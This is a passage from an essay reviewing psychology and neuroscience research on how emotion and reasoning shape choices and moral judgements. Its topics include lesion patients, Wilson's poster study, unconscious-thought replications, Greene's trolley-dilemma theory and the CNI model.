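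Part of this apparent consistency could be guesswork. Random answers show no Allais pattern on average, because they don't favor certain outcomes. The patients chose the riskier option in about half of the 12 questions about gains and half of the 12 about losses, as they would have by guessing. They were not guessing throughout, since on simpler questions about gains they picked the better option 75% of the time, about as often as the other groups. On simpler questions about losses, however, they did so only 61% of the time, compared with 74% for healthy people. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but in groups this small it could easily be real.

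A popular explanation of the paradox is that people avoid lottery B because they anticipate the regret of drawing ticket 90 when they could have had €500,000. Bertoux and colleagues expected the patients to feel less regret, but learning what they would have won by choosing differently affected the patients' reported satisfaction about as much as other people's. The patients may have felt regret without anticipating it, or they may have reported what they knew people are supposed to feel.

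The patients also made some very poor choices in that second task, which used imaginary money. In a typical question, they chose between an 80% chance of gaining $500 with a 20% chance of losing $500, and a 20% chance of gaining $2,000 with an 80% chance of losing $2,000. The first option gains $300 on average and the second loses $1,200. The patients chose the riskier option 40% of the time, compared with 14% for healthy people.

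Manuel, Roquet and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions between decision-making and emotion in behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease*, found another impairment. People with behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia were more likely than healthy people to prefer a small sum now to a larger one later, even though irrelevant emotional pictures shown before the choice did not affect their decisions.

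### Biases that survive the damage

If emotion causes biases in general, damage to emotional areas of the brain should weaken most of them. The framing effect is a good test because it depends on wording alone. Suppose someone has €50 and can either keep €10 for certain or take a 20% chance of keeping it all. Both options leave €10 on average, but people gamble more often when the experimenter describes the safe option as losing €40 than as keeping €10. Brain scans have linked this effect to the amygdala.

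In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested 34-year-old twins with a rare disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. Healthy women gambled 22.6 percentage points more often when the safe option was worded as a loss. The twins' differences were 15 and 18 points, well within the normal range. They seemed more willing to gamble overall, which fits the other amygdala studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the disease is present from birth, other parts of the twins' brains may have taken over some of the amygdala's functions.

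The evidence on the vmPFC weighs further against a general gain in rationality. In *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making*, Kroker, Wyczesany and colleagues (2022) passed a weak electric current through the heads of 37 healthy volunteers for ten minutes. The current was meant to make the vmPFC more active on one day and less active on another. The volunteers showed a smaller framing effect after the current meant to increase activity than after the one meant to reduce it. They also gambled more when the odds were good and less when they were bad, and won slightly more money.

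The study had no session with a fake current, so it can't show whether the exciting current helped or the inhibiting one did harm. The current also reached neighbouring areas, and the analysis of winnings treated thousands of choices by the same few dozen people as independent, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. But Kroker and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with vmPFC damage had a larger framing effect than healthy people. If that result and MJ's are both right, damage to the same region can make people less attached to their previous bets and more sensitive to the wording of a choice.

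## Healthy people asked to reason instead of feel

Brain damage changes many things at once, and patients like MJ have had decades to adapt to it. Experiments on healthy people avoid both problems because researchers can randomly assign them to different ways of deciding. Some researchers rush people or give them a second task while they decide, often in moral dilemmas. Others have asked people to explain their preferences before choosing, stopped them from thinking about a choice, or compared options that arouse feeling with options that don't.

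### Explaining a preference can change it

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed with the experts less than the other students did.

In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons did harm by drawing attention to poor criteria, and that evaluating everything did harm by making the courses seem more alike.

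Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for taste, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and asked people how happy they were with their own choices.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the written reasons away, so the women had little motive to stay consistent with them. All the women then rated the posters on a scale from 1 to 9. Once they thought the experiment was over, they each picked a poster to take home, with nobody watching.

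| Poster | Rating, no reasons | Rating, gave reasons | Chose it, no reasons | Chose it, gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Eight of the 22 women who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 in the comparison group. About 25 days later, another researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. Both groups had liked their posters equally on the day they chose them, so the disappointment came later. This is somewhat surprising, because people usually grow fonder of a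 thing once they have chosen it.

### Reasons that are easy to say

Wilson and colleagues think people often can't tell why they like something, so they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone who likes a Monet painting of a haystack might find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject. She then adopts the opinion her reasons imply and bases her choice on it.

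This can be written as a change in weights. Suppose a woman judges posters by beauty, which is hard to describe, and by humour, which is easy. She gives the Monet 9 for beauty and 1 for humour, and a cat poster 3 and 8. Her overall liking is:

liking = *w* × beauty + (1 − *w*) × humour

With her usual weight of *w* = 0.8, she rates the Monet poster 7.4 and the cat poster 4.0. If listing reasons lowers *w* to 0.3, the Monet falls to 3.4 and the cat rises to 6.5, so she takes the cat poster home. A few weeks later, she has stopped analysing posters, *w* has returned to 0.8, and she rates the cat poster 4.0 again.

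The written reasons fit this account. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Choosing by the number of reasons would therefore have favored the humorous posters, but the comparison group overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. The opinion implied by each woman's reasons also closely predicted her ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93.

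The change was largest among women who had taken few art courses. Those who gave no reasons rated the paintings at 7.39 and the humorous posters at 3.63, while those who gave reasons rated the paintings at 5.56 and the posters at 6.08. Women with more art education still clearly preferred the paintings after giving reasons. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject have more consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind are likely to support what they already felt. The difference between the two groups of women was not statistically significant, but an earlier experiment on political attitudes had found the same pattern.

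One result fits less well with the idea that people regret a choice because giving reasons changed it. The women who gave reasons but still took a painting should then have been content, but their average satisfaction was −0.10, against 0.23 for the women who took a painting without giving reasons. Perhaps some who gave reasons would normally have preferred the other painting, or perhaps analysing a choice makes people less happy with it even when they don't change it.

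The experiment was also small. If one more woman in the comparison group had taken a humorous poster and one fewer in the other group, the difference in choices would not have been statistically significant. A later experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Olden provides some further support. *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) reports that people in that experiment who thought hard about five posters were less satisfied with their choice than people who only looked at them briefly. The paper also cites evidence that deliberation can make someone's evaluations of the same object less consistent over time. Patients with vmPFC damage show a more severe form of this inconsistency.

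### Leaving a hard choice to the unconscious

Dijksterhuis and colleagues went further and argued that people choose better between complicated options if they don't consciously think about them at all. In their theory, conscious thought is precise but can handle only a little information, while unconscious thought is less precise but can combine a lot of information into one impression. They therefore predicted that conscious thought would be better for simple choices, such as which oven gloves to buy, and unconscious thought for complicated ones, such as which house to buy.

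In one experiment, participants were given descriptions of four imaginary cars, each with four attributes in the simple version and twelve in the complex version. Three-quarters of the best car's attributes were good, compared with half for two others and a quarter for the worst. Participants then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. People who had thought about the cars usually picked the best one in the simple version but did poorly in the complex version. People who had solved anagrams did about equally well in both. Each of the four conditions had only 18 to 22 people.

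The researchers also questioned 27 shoppers leaving IKEA, where people mostly buy furniture, and 27 leaving Bijenkorf, a Dutch department store that sells simpler things such as clothes and kitchen accessories. A few weeks later, the IKEA customers who had thought more about their purchase were less satisfied with it, while the Bijenkorf customers who had thought more were more satisfied. The researchers did not assign anyone to think more or less, so doubts about a purchase may have caused the extra thinking. For example, a person may spend weeks thinking about a sofa because no sofa in the shop is quite right.

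Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the laboratory result. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, tested 98 Australian students and found no benefit from distraction, then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence for one. Supporters of the theory replied with their own meta-analysis, in which the benefit depended on details such as how long the distraction lasted and whether it was an anagram or a word search. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, ran experiments under the recommended conditions and still found no benefit, though each experiment had at most 48 people.

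Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *On making the right choice*, tested 399 students at the University of Amsterdam, where the original experiments had taken place. The students read 48 facts about four cars or four flats, one every 2.5 seconds. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after being distracted by a word search for three minutes. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, which was not a statistically significant difference. In six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters, the figures were 31% and 62%. The new results were about eight times as likely under the hypothesis that distraction has no effect as under a prediction based on those six experiments.

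The same researchers also combined 61 comparisons from published studies. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 4 favoured deliberation and 12, all from relatively small studies, favoured distraction. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 standard deviations, but this fell to 0.018 after a correction for small studies that had probably gone unpublished. The correction relies on guesses about the missing studies, but even without it, the larger published studies showed no advantage for distraction. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) also found that distraction did not significantly improve the accuracy of medical decisions among experts and novices combined.

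So there is no good reason to distract yourself instead of thinking when you choose something like a house. But deliberation did no better than a word search in the large experiment, which is evidence against the view that careful reasoning always helps. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion while reading the facts, and that neither deliberation nor distraction then changes it. The timings support this, because students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate.

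If that explanation is right, both groups relied on the same early impression, and the experiments never compared conscious with unconscious thought. The experiments also made deliberation unusually hard, because the students could see the names and pictures of the options while they thought, but not the facts about them. The "best" option was the one with the most desirable properties, so anyone with a written list could have found it by counting.

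The failure of this theory does not refute the jam and poster studies, which made a different comparison. Their participants did not have to rely on memory in the same way, and the explanation for their results does not require people to reason unconsciously while distracted. But these studies were about as small as the distraction studies that misled researchers, so the true effect of giving reasons may well be weaker than the published figures suggest.

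### Valuing by feeling and by calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich introduced the opposite problem by asking how long someone who is willing to work three hours for $30 would be willing to work for $60. A person who calculates at the same hourly rate will say six hours. Someone who goes by how pleasant getting the money would be may say little more than three, because $60 feels much like $30.

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguished valuation by feeling from valuation by calculation. They found that when people rely on feeling, the value they assign to something jumps when the quantity rises above zero and then stays almost flat, whereas when they calculate, it rises more steadily with quantity.

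A simple formula shows the range between these extremes:

hours = 3 × (pay ÷ 30)^*s*

Doubling the pay doubles the hours to six when *s* is 1, but when *s* is 0 the answer stays at three hours for any pay above zero. With *s* at 0.32, the average for people in Li and colleagues' model of the card game, someone would work about 3 hours and 45 minutes for $60. The model only describes the card players' choices, so it doesn't prove that they were going by feeling.

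One of Hsee and Rottenstreich's experiments compared music books, which arouse feeling, with cash, which arouses less. The monetary value of the reward made less difference to people when the reward was books. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one replication of this work, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and records its outcome as "mixed". The difference between books and cash appeared again, but it explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers in the original experiment and 1% in the replication. Feeling does seem to make people less sensitive to quantity, but almost complete insensitivity is an extreme case and probably doesn't describe well how most people value most things.

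### Which choices suffer from reasoning

Giving reasons seems most likely to spoil a choice when people will judge the result by how much they enjoy it, know little about the subject, and can easily describe only the less important features of the options. Choosing a poster meets all three conditions for many people, but choosing a can opener doesn't because, as Wilson and colleagues point out, the few reasons people can think of for liking one are probably the real reasons. Reasoning can help when a feeling is itself the problem, as with anxiety about giving a speech.

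Calculation is more useful when amounts or probabilities matter and the chooser can state them. This was true in the investment game, where the healthy players who stopped investing after a loss would have done better to base their choices on the average payoff.

Many important choices involve both calculation and feeling. Someone choosing a flat should work out the rent and the cost of travelling to work rather than estimate them by feel. But if she also tries to explain why she prefers one living room to another, she may cite the number of sockets even if that has little to do with her preference. Earlier experiments cited by Wilson and colleagues found that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes in the way that explaining it does. She could therefore calculate the costs and leave her liking for the room unexplained, though these studies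 did not test that combination.

None of these experiments removed affect-like evaluation. In the poster study, 22% of the reasons the women wrote down were feelings or memories, such as that a poster conveyed calm. Their later disappointment also depended on feelings that remained after the analysis, since according to Wilson they regretted choosing the cat poster because their usual way of judging posters returned. The instruction only changed how much they relied on that judgement for a few minutes.

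When Elliot tried to choose a restaurant, he too considered features that are easy to put into words, such as seating plans and menus. But he could not choose at all, while the women chose a poster easily and found out later that they didn't much like it. If his quick evaluations really had gone, he had no earlier preference for the reasons to distort, and none to return to afterwards.

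## Moral judgement after damage to emotional responses

A bad choice of poster or card deck harms only the person choosing, but many choices also affect other people. One function of affect-like evaluation might be to stop us from hurting them. Psychologists usually study this with sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical cases in which harming one person would save several.

The two best-known cases involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say you should. In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge above the track beside a large stranger. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Most people say you should not push him, although the numbers are the same.

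Researchers call accepting the harm for the better total outcome the utilitarian response, and refusing to do so the deontological response. Deontological theories, such as Kant's, hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. A person can give the utilitarian response without being a utilitarian.

### Greene's two processes

Philosophers have struggled to find a principle that separates the two cases. One candidate is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the person on the side track is merely in the way. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, point to a version in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless the one person's body stops it. Turning the trolley in this version also uses the one person as a means, but most people still accept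 it.

Greene and his colleagues suggested that the difference is emotional, because the thought of pushing a man to his death upsets people more than the thought of hitting a switch. They developed this into a dual-process theory of moral judgement, in which something about the footbridge case triggers an automatic negative response, regardless of how many people the push would save. People can also reason deliberately about the outcomes, which favours saving the five. This reasoning usually determines their judgement in the switch case, where the automatic response is weak. In the footbridge case the response is strong and usually prevails, though a person can override it with effort.

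In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) adds that the dual-process theory could be right even if nobody knew what triggers the emotional response. Physical force seems to be one of the triggers. When Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated trolley experiments in 45 countries, people in Western, Eastern and Southern countries were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force. This is good evidence about which acts people find worse, but it doesn't show how they reach their answers.

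The first evidence about the process came from two brain-scanning experiments in 2001. In each, nine people judged 60 dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, produced more activity than "impersonal" ones in areas that earlier scans had linked with emotion, and less in some areas linked with working memory. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) looked at difficult personal dilemmas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps with deliberate control, was more active when people accepted the harm than when they refused.

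In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue that these scans are a weak test of the theory because each of the areas does several jobs. The supposedly emotional areas, for example, are also active when people rest or let their minds wander. The 2004 results also didn't fit the theory fully, since one area linked with emotion was more active when people gave the utilitarian response. And a scan can't show whether an emotion produced a judgement or followed from it.

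### Six patients and fifty scenarios

Patients with weakened emotions provide a better test, because if emotion merely follows from moral judgement, losing it should leave the judgements unchanged. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides as adults. All six had abnormal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. A psychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and found all three severely impaired in five of the six. Their intelligence was generally intact.

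The patients read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed, as did two comparison groups of 12 people, one healthy and one with brain damage elsewhere. The researchers divided the personal scenarios into "low-conflict" cases, which almost everyone in the comparison groups answered the same way, and "high-conflict" cases, on which they disagreed.

| Scenarios | Number | Example | Patients with vmPFC damage |
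|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | Travelling by bus or train | No significant difference |
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar towards one person | No significant difference |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid caring for it | Always refused, like nearly everyone else |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Accepted the harm more often |

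In the high-conflict cases, the patients' odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. Greene's 2009 paper describes this as about five times more utilitarian judgements, which overstates the difference. If a healthy person accepts 40% of the harmful actions, their odds of accepting are 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives an acceptance rate of about 76%, which is less than double.

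The difference from healthy people was only just statistically significant, as one might expect with six patients, but the patients accepted the harm more often than both comparison groups in all 13 cases. Quinlan and Cohen report that five professional philosophers thought fewer than half of the dilemmas set a utilitarian option against a deontological one.

The low-conflict cases show that people can reject a terrible act without a normal emotional reaction to it. Healthy volunteers had rated the acts in these cases about as emotional as those in the high-conflict cases, yet the patients rejected every one. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, including one against harming people and one in favour of the greater total benefit. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks the first rule and has no support from the second, but the two rules conflict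 when smothering a baby would save others. This suggestion does not explain why the patients so often chose the greater benefit in such conflicts, though perhaps emotion normally gives the rule against harm much of its weight.

### Later studies of patients

Ciaramelli and colleagues (2007) independently found a similar result in seven patients with vmPFC damage, who accepted personal harms more often and decided faster than healthy people. Critics suspected that some of these dilemmas were low-conflict, but Greene replied that this would not explain why the patients differed from healthy people.

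The change may not be limited to harm that patients would cause directly. According to Messimeris and colleagues, later work found that patients gave the utilitarian response more often whether they would cause the harm directly or indirectly. A theory in which the damage only removes an emotional reaction against pushing people would not predict the increase for indirect harm.

Skin conductance links the missing emotion to the answer more directly. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment by Moretto and others in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to the dilemmas were less likely to accept the harm. Patients with vmPFC damage had no such response before accepting it. As in the card game, this is only a correlation.

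Other groups show a similar pattern. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients with less grey matter in the vmPFC gave more utilitarian responses, although the disease had done more damage in the temporal lobes. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links the same responses to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, and attributes them to weaker concern for the victim.

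Koenigs and colleagues had concluded that the vmPFC is critical for intuitive moral judgement but not for conscious reasoning. Cameron and colleagues (2018) found evidence against the second claim. They asked people to judge whether an action was wrong while ignoring another action shown just before it. In healthy people, a distracting transgression tends to influence the next judgement, which gives a measure of spontaneous moral reactions. Patients with vmPFC damage had weaker spontaneous reactions to the transgressions and were also less accurate about the actions they were deliberately judging. If the damage impairs deliberate judgement as well as spontaneous reactions, the patients' utilitarian responses can't simply be what healthy reasoning produces without emotion.

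### Unfair offers

Behaviour in the ultimatum game also gives reason to doubt that these patients choose by unemotional calculation. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about the payoff should therefore accept $2 out of $10. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that patients with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did.

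Koenigs and colleagues explain the two results by two effects of the damage. The patients usually feel little, especially for other people, but they can become irritable and angry when someone frustrates them. The death of the stranger on the bridge calls for sympathy with an imaginary person, whereas an unfair offer is a real slight to the patient. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) also rejects a simple explanation based on weaker emotion, and adds that players in economic games win or lose real money, while people judging a sacrificial dilemma don't have to act.

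Messimeris and colleagues report that the patients were no angrier than other people after unfair offers, which counts against the anger explanation. In another experiment, patients rejected more offers than usual only when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later. When they could see the cash, they rejected offers at the normal rate. This suggests that the promised money motivated them too little, rather than that they reacted too strongly to the insult. A more recent study found that patients were more willing than other people to accept unfair offers, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

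Patients also gave less money than other people to anonymous strangers, including strangers who were suffering. When an investor entrusted them with money that then tripled in value, they returned less of it. If the damage had made them care more about the total good, we would expect them to be more generous to people in need. In one other study, however, patients were more likely to contribute to a common pot that benefited the whole group.

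Nobody knows what these patients would do on a real footbridge. Even healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases may not reliably predict their behaviour. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. Among people who only read about the mice, 34% chose not to press the button, compared with 16% of those who had the cages in front of them.

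### Failed attempts and selfish acts

If a woman stirs sugar into a colleague's coffee thinking it is poison, most people condemn her because she meant to kill him. Young and colleagues (2010) found that patients with vmPFC damage judged failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder, more permissible than other people did.

A review of patient studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also judge accidents abnormally, because they go mainly by what happened and neglect what the person intended. This habit could by itself produce utilitarian responses to a dilemma about killing a stranger to save others, since the patients would count the deaths and neglect the intention to kill. But it isn't good reasoning about consequences, because it overlooks the risk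 that a woman who tries to poison someone with a substance that turns out to be harmless may try again with real poison.

Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) gave people who had suffered the damage in childhood simple scenarios in which someone could benefit by breaking a moral rule or physically hurting another person. Those participants were more likely than comparison participants to approve of the selfish acts. People who had suffered the damage as adults rejected selfish rule-breaking as often as comparison participants did, which fits the low-conflict results from 2007.

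The contrast matches the one between Elliot and the two young adults injured as infants, and is open to the same doubt about how early damage affects the rest of the brain.

### Does the utilitarian response take longer?

The patients' answers suggest that emotion affects moral judgement. Greene also claims that people need controlled reasoning to give the utilitarian response when their emotional response against it is strong. If so, people should take longer to accept pushing the stranger than to refuse, and a distraction should make accepting harder.

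McGuire and colleagues later showed that the 2001 experiments' apparent support for the first prediction was an artefact. Some of the personal dilemmas offered no good reason to do the harm, and people rejected these quickly. Suppose people take six seconds to answer a hard dilemma either way and three seconds to reject an easy one. If half of all rejections come from easy dilemmas, the average rejection takes 4.5 seconds and the average acceptance takes six, even though no one had to override an emotional response. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, the difference in response times disappeared. Greene accepted this in his 2009 reply and called their work "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work".

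He relied instead on a new experiment, which Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) had described in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. People judged high-conflict dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and in one condition they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This extra task slowed their utilitarian responses but not their refusals, and it did not make utilitarian responses less common. If people need controlled reasoning to override the alarm, the extra task should have prevented some of them from overriding it.

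Other experiments have found that memory tasks can reduce utilitarian responses. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people remember a pattern of dots while they considered killing one person to save either five or 500. A harder pattern made people less willing to kill one to save five, but made no difference when the killing would save 500. This suggests that people can recognize a large enough benefit without much thought. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) cites more experiments in which memory tasks had this effect, but describes the question as still in dispute.

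*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), the largest of these studies, found no significant effect of time pressure on answers to dilemmas. The 543 people who answered under time pressure gave the utilitarian response 48.6% of the time, and the 559 who had to wait before answering gave it 45.3% of the time. This difference was in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory predicts. A separate experiment also found no significant difference between 143 people who had a distracting task and 168 who did not. Any general effect of time pressure on these answers is probably small.

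### First answers and second thoughts

Bago and De Neys (2019) asked each person to answer twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after thinking about it. This can show whether anyone changed their mind, which comparing hurried people with unhurried ones can't. Quinlan and Cohen give the study's approximate results, and the figure in the last row is calculated from them.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of answers |
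|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 5% |

People who ended with the utilitarian response had already given it at the start about 87% of the time. So most utilitarian responses did not come from slow reasoning that corrected a quick refusal. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) reports that people who give the deontological response still sense the conflict when a second task occupies their working memory. They seem to notice the case for saving more people without working it out.

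The same figures are partly consistent with Greene's original idea. People who first refused the harm changed their answer about half the time, while those who first accepted it did so only about 6% of the time. Few people changed their answer overall, but those who did mostly moved towards the utilitarian response. The very high rate of acceptance also suggests that many of these dilemmas did not arouse the strong aversion that the footbridge case does, which would have left reasoning with little to override.

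### Greene's revised theory

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene gave up the claim that one process is reliably faster. He was responding to De Neys's argument in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) that these dilemmas may simply produce two competing intuitions. Greene agrees that both answers come to mind quickly and that people need further processing to decide between them, but he still thinks different processes produce the two answers. One is a feeling that the act is wrong, which depends on details, such as whether it involves pushing someone, that people find hard to justify as morally important. The other is an explicit understanding of harms and benefits, which can be quick when the comparison is only between five lives and one.

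Greene's main evidence is that damage to different parts of the brain changes people's answers in opposite directions. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus has a role in memory and also helps people imagine scenes. These patients gave the utilitarian response less often than healthy people did, and their skin conductance showed greater emotional arousal. Greene cites a second study with similar results and notes one that disagrees. He also cites work in which people with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala, which helps in pursuing goals, were less likely to accept the harm.

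Greene thinks these patients have lost some of their ability to represent an action's consequences, so their feelings about the act itself dominate. On this view, weighing consequences also involves emotion, because a person has to care about the five people on the track.

Opposite effects are better evidence for the theory than response times were, but they don't require two separate processes. Suppose a person makes a single comparison:

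tendency to accept = weight given to the lives saved − aversion to the act

People accept more harm when damage weakens the aversion and less when damage strengthens it. The hippocampal patients' greater arousal fits this account as well as it fits Greene's. Quinlan and Cohen describe a similar proposal, in which people have both considerations available from the start and weigh them against each other. They also object that researchers usually infer a person's reasoning from the answer alone, although someone could refuse to push the stranger after thinking carefully about the consequences, or agree to push at random.

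Aversion to the act influences the answer under both Greene's theory and the single-comparison account, so the evidence from vmPFC patients fits either one. A clearer test would be to find an injury that made people care less whether an act saved five lives or 500 but left their aversion to the act unchanged.

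## Whether the changed moral judgements are better

Patients with vmPFC damage are more willing than other people to accept killing one person to save several. Even if this is the right answer, it doesn't show that the damage improved their moral judgement, because they might give it for at least three reasons. They may care more about how many people live, which sounds like an improvement. They may instead mind killing less or generally prefer doing something to doing nothing, and neither of these sounds like an improvement.

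The standard dilemmas can't separate these reasons, because accepting the sacrifice always means both breaking a rule and taking action. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) illustrates the problem with a changed footbridge case. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley. His fall would kill him and save the five, but you could grab his arm. The utilitarian response is now to do nothing. Someone who won't push the man in the original case and won't grab his arm in this one may simply prefer not to get involved.

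### Three people with the same score

In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model to separate the three reasons. Each story in the test comes in four versions.

In one story, which has four versions, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a rare virus. In two versions, the only drug that stops the virus from spreading will kill her, because she has an immune deficiency. In the other two, she will die unless she goes home for treatment, but taking her out of quarantine could spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

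Suppose four people each judge ten stories in all four versions. The table gives invented figures for how many of the proposed actions they accept and uses the virus story as the example.

| Proposed action | Dora | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the fatal drug to stop a deadly virus | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Give her the fatal drug to prevent stomach cramps | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Send her home, risking an outbreak of cramps | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
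| Send her home, risking a deadly outbreak | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A trolley experiment contains only cases like the first row, where Ana, Ben and Carl all look equally utilitarian compared with Dora. The other rows show that Ana pays close attention to what is at stake, Ben accepts an action equally often whether it kills the student or saves her, and Carl accepts more actions of every kind.

An earlier method, process dissociation, uses only the first two rows. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, applied it to moral dilemmas. It assumes that outcomes decide a share *U* of a person's answers, and that in the remaining cases the person refuses to do harm with probability *D*:

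harms accepted when they bring a greater benefit = *U* + (1 − *U*)(1 − *D*)

harms accepted when they do not = (1 − *U*)(1 − *D*)

The difference between these two shares is *U*. Dora's *U* is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and her *D* is 0.75. Ana's *U* is 0.6. Ben and Carl have the same *U* as Dora but a lower *D*, 0.5. So process dissociation distinguishes Ana from Ben and Carl, but it can't distinguish Ben from Carl, because acting means doing harm in both rows.

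The CNI model uses all four rows. It estimates its scores by fitting a set of equations to the answers, but Gawronski and Ng also describe a simpler method that almost always gives equivalent results:

*C* = share of actions accepted when benefits exceed costs − share accepted when they do not

*N* = share accepted when a moral rule requires the action − share accepted when a rule forbids it

*A* = share of all actions accepted

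| Score | Dora | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*, sensitivity to consequences | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *N*, sensitivity to moral norms | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| *A*, readiness to act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

These four people each accept a share of trolley-like sacrifices equal to *A* + (*C* − *N*)/2. Dora's share is 0.4. Ana, Ben and Carl each have a share of 0.6 because they each differ from Dora in one score.

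Some evidence suggests that these scores measure real differences. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered only *U*, while a procedure meant to increase empathy raised only *D*. When people took the CNI test twice, a month apart, their scores for consequences and norms were fairly stable (correlations above 0.8), but their general preference for inaction was much less stable (0.41).

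Critics object that people often disagree with the researchers about which action has the better outcome or breaks a rule. Gawronski and Ng reply that the scores describe only how answers change when the story changes, not what people are thinking. I think this is a fair defence of the test, but it means a high *C* doesn't prove that someone weighed up the outcomes.

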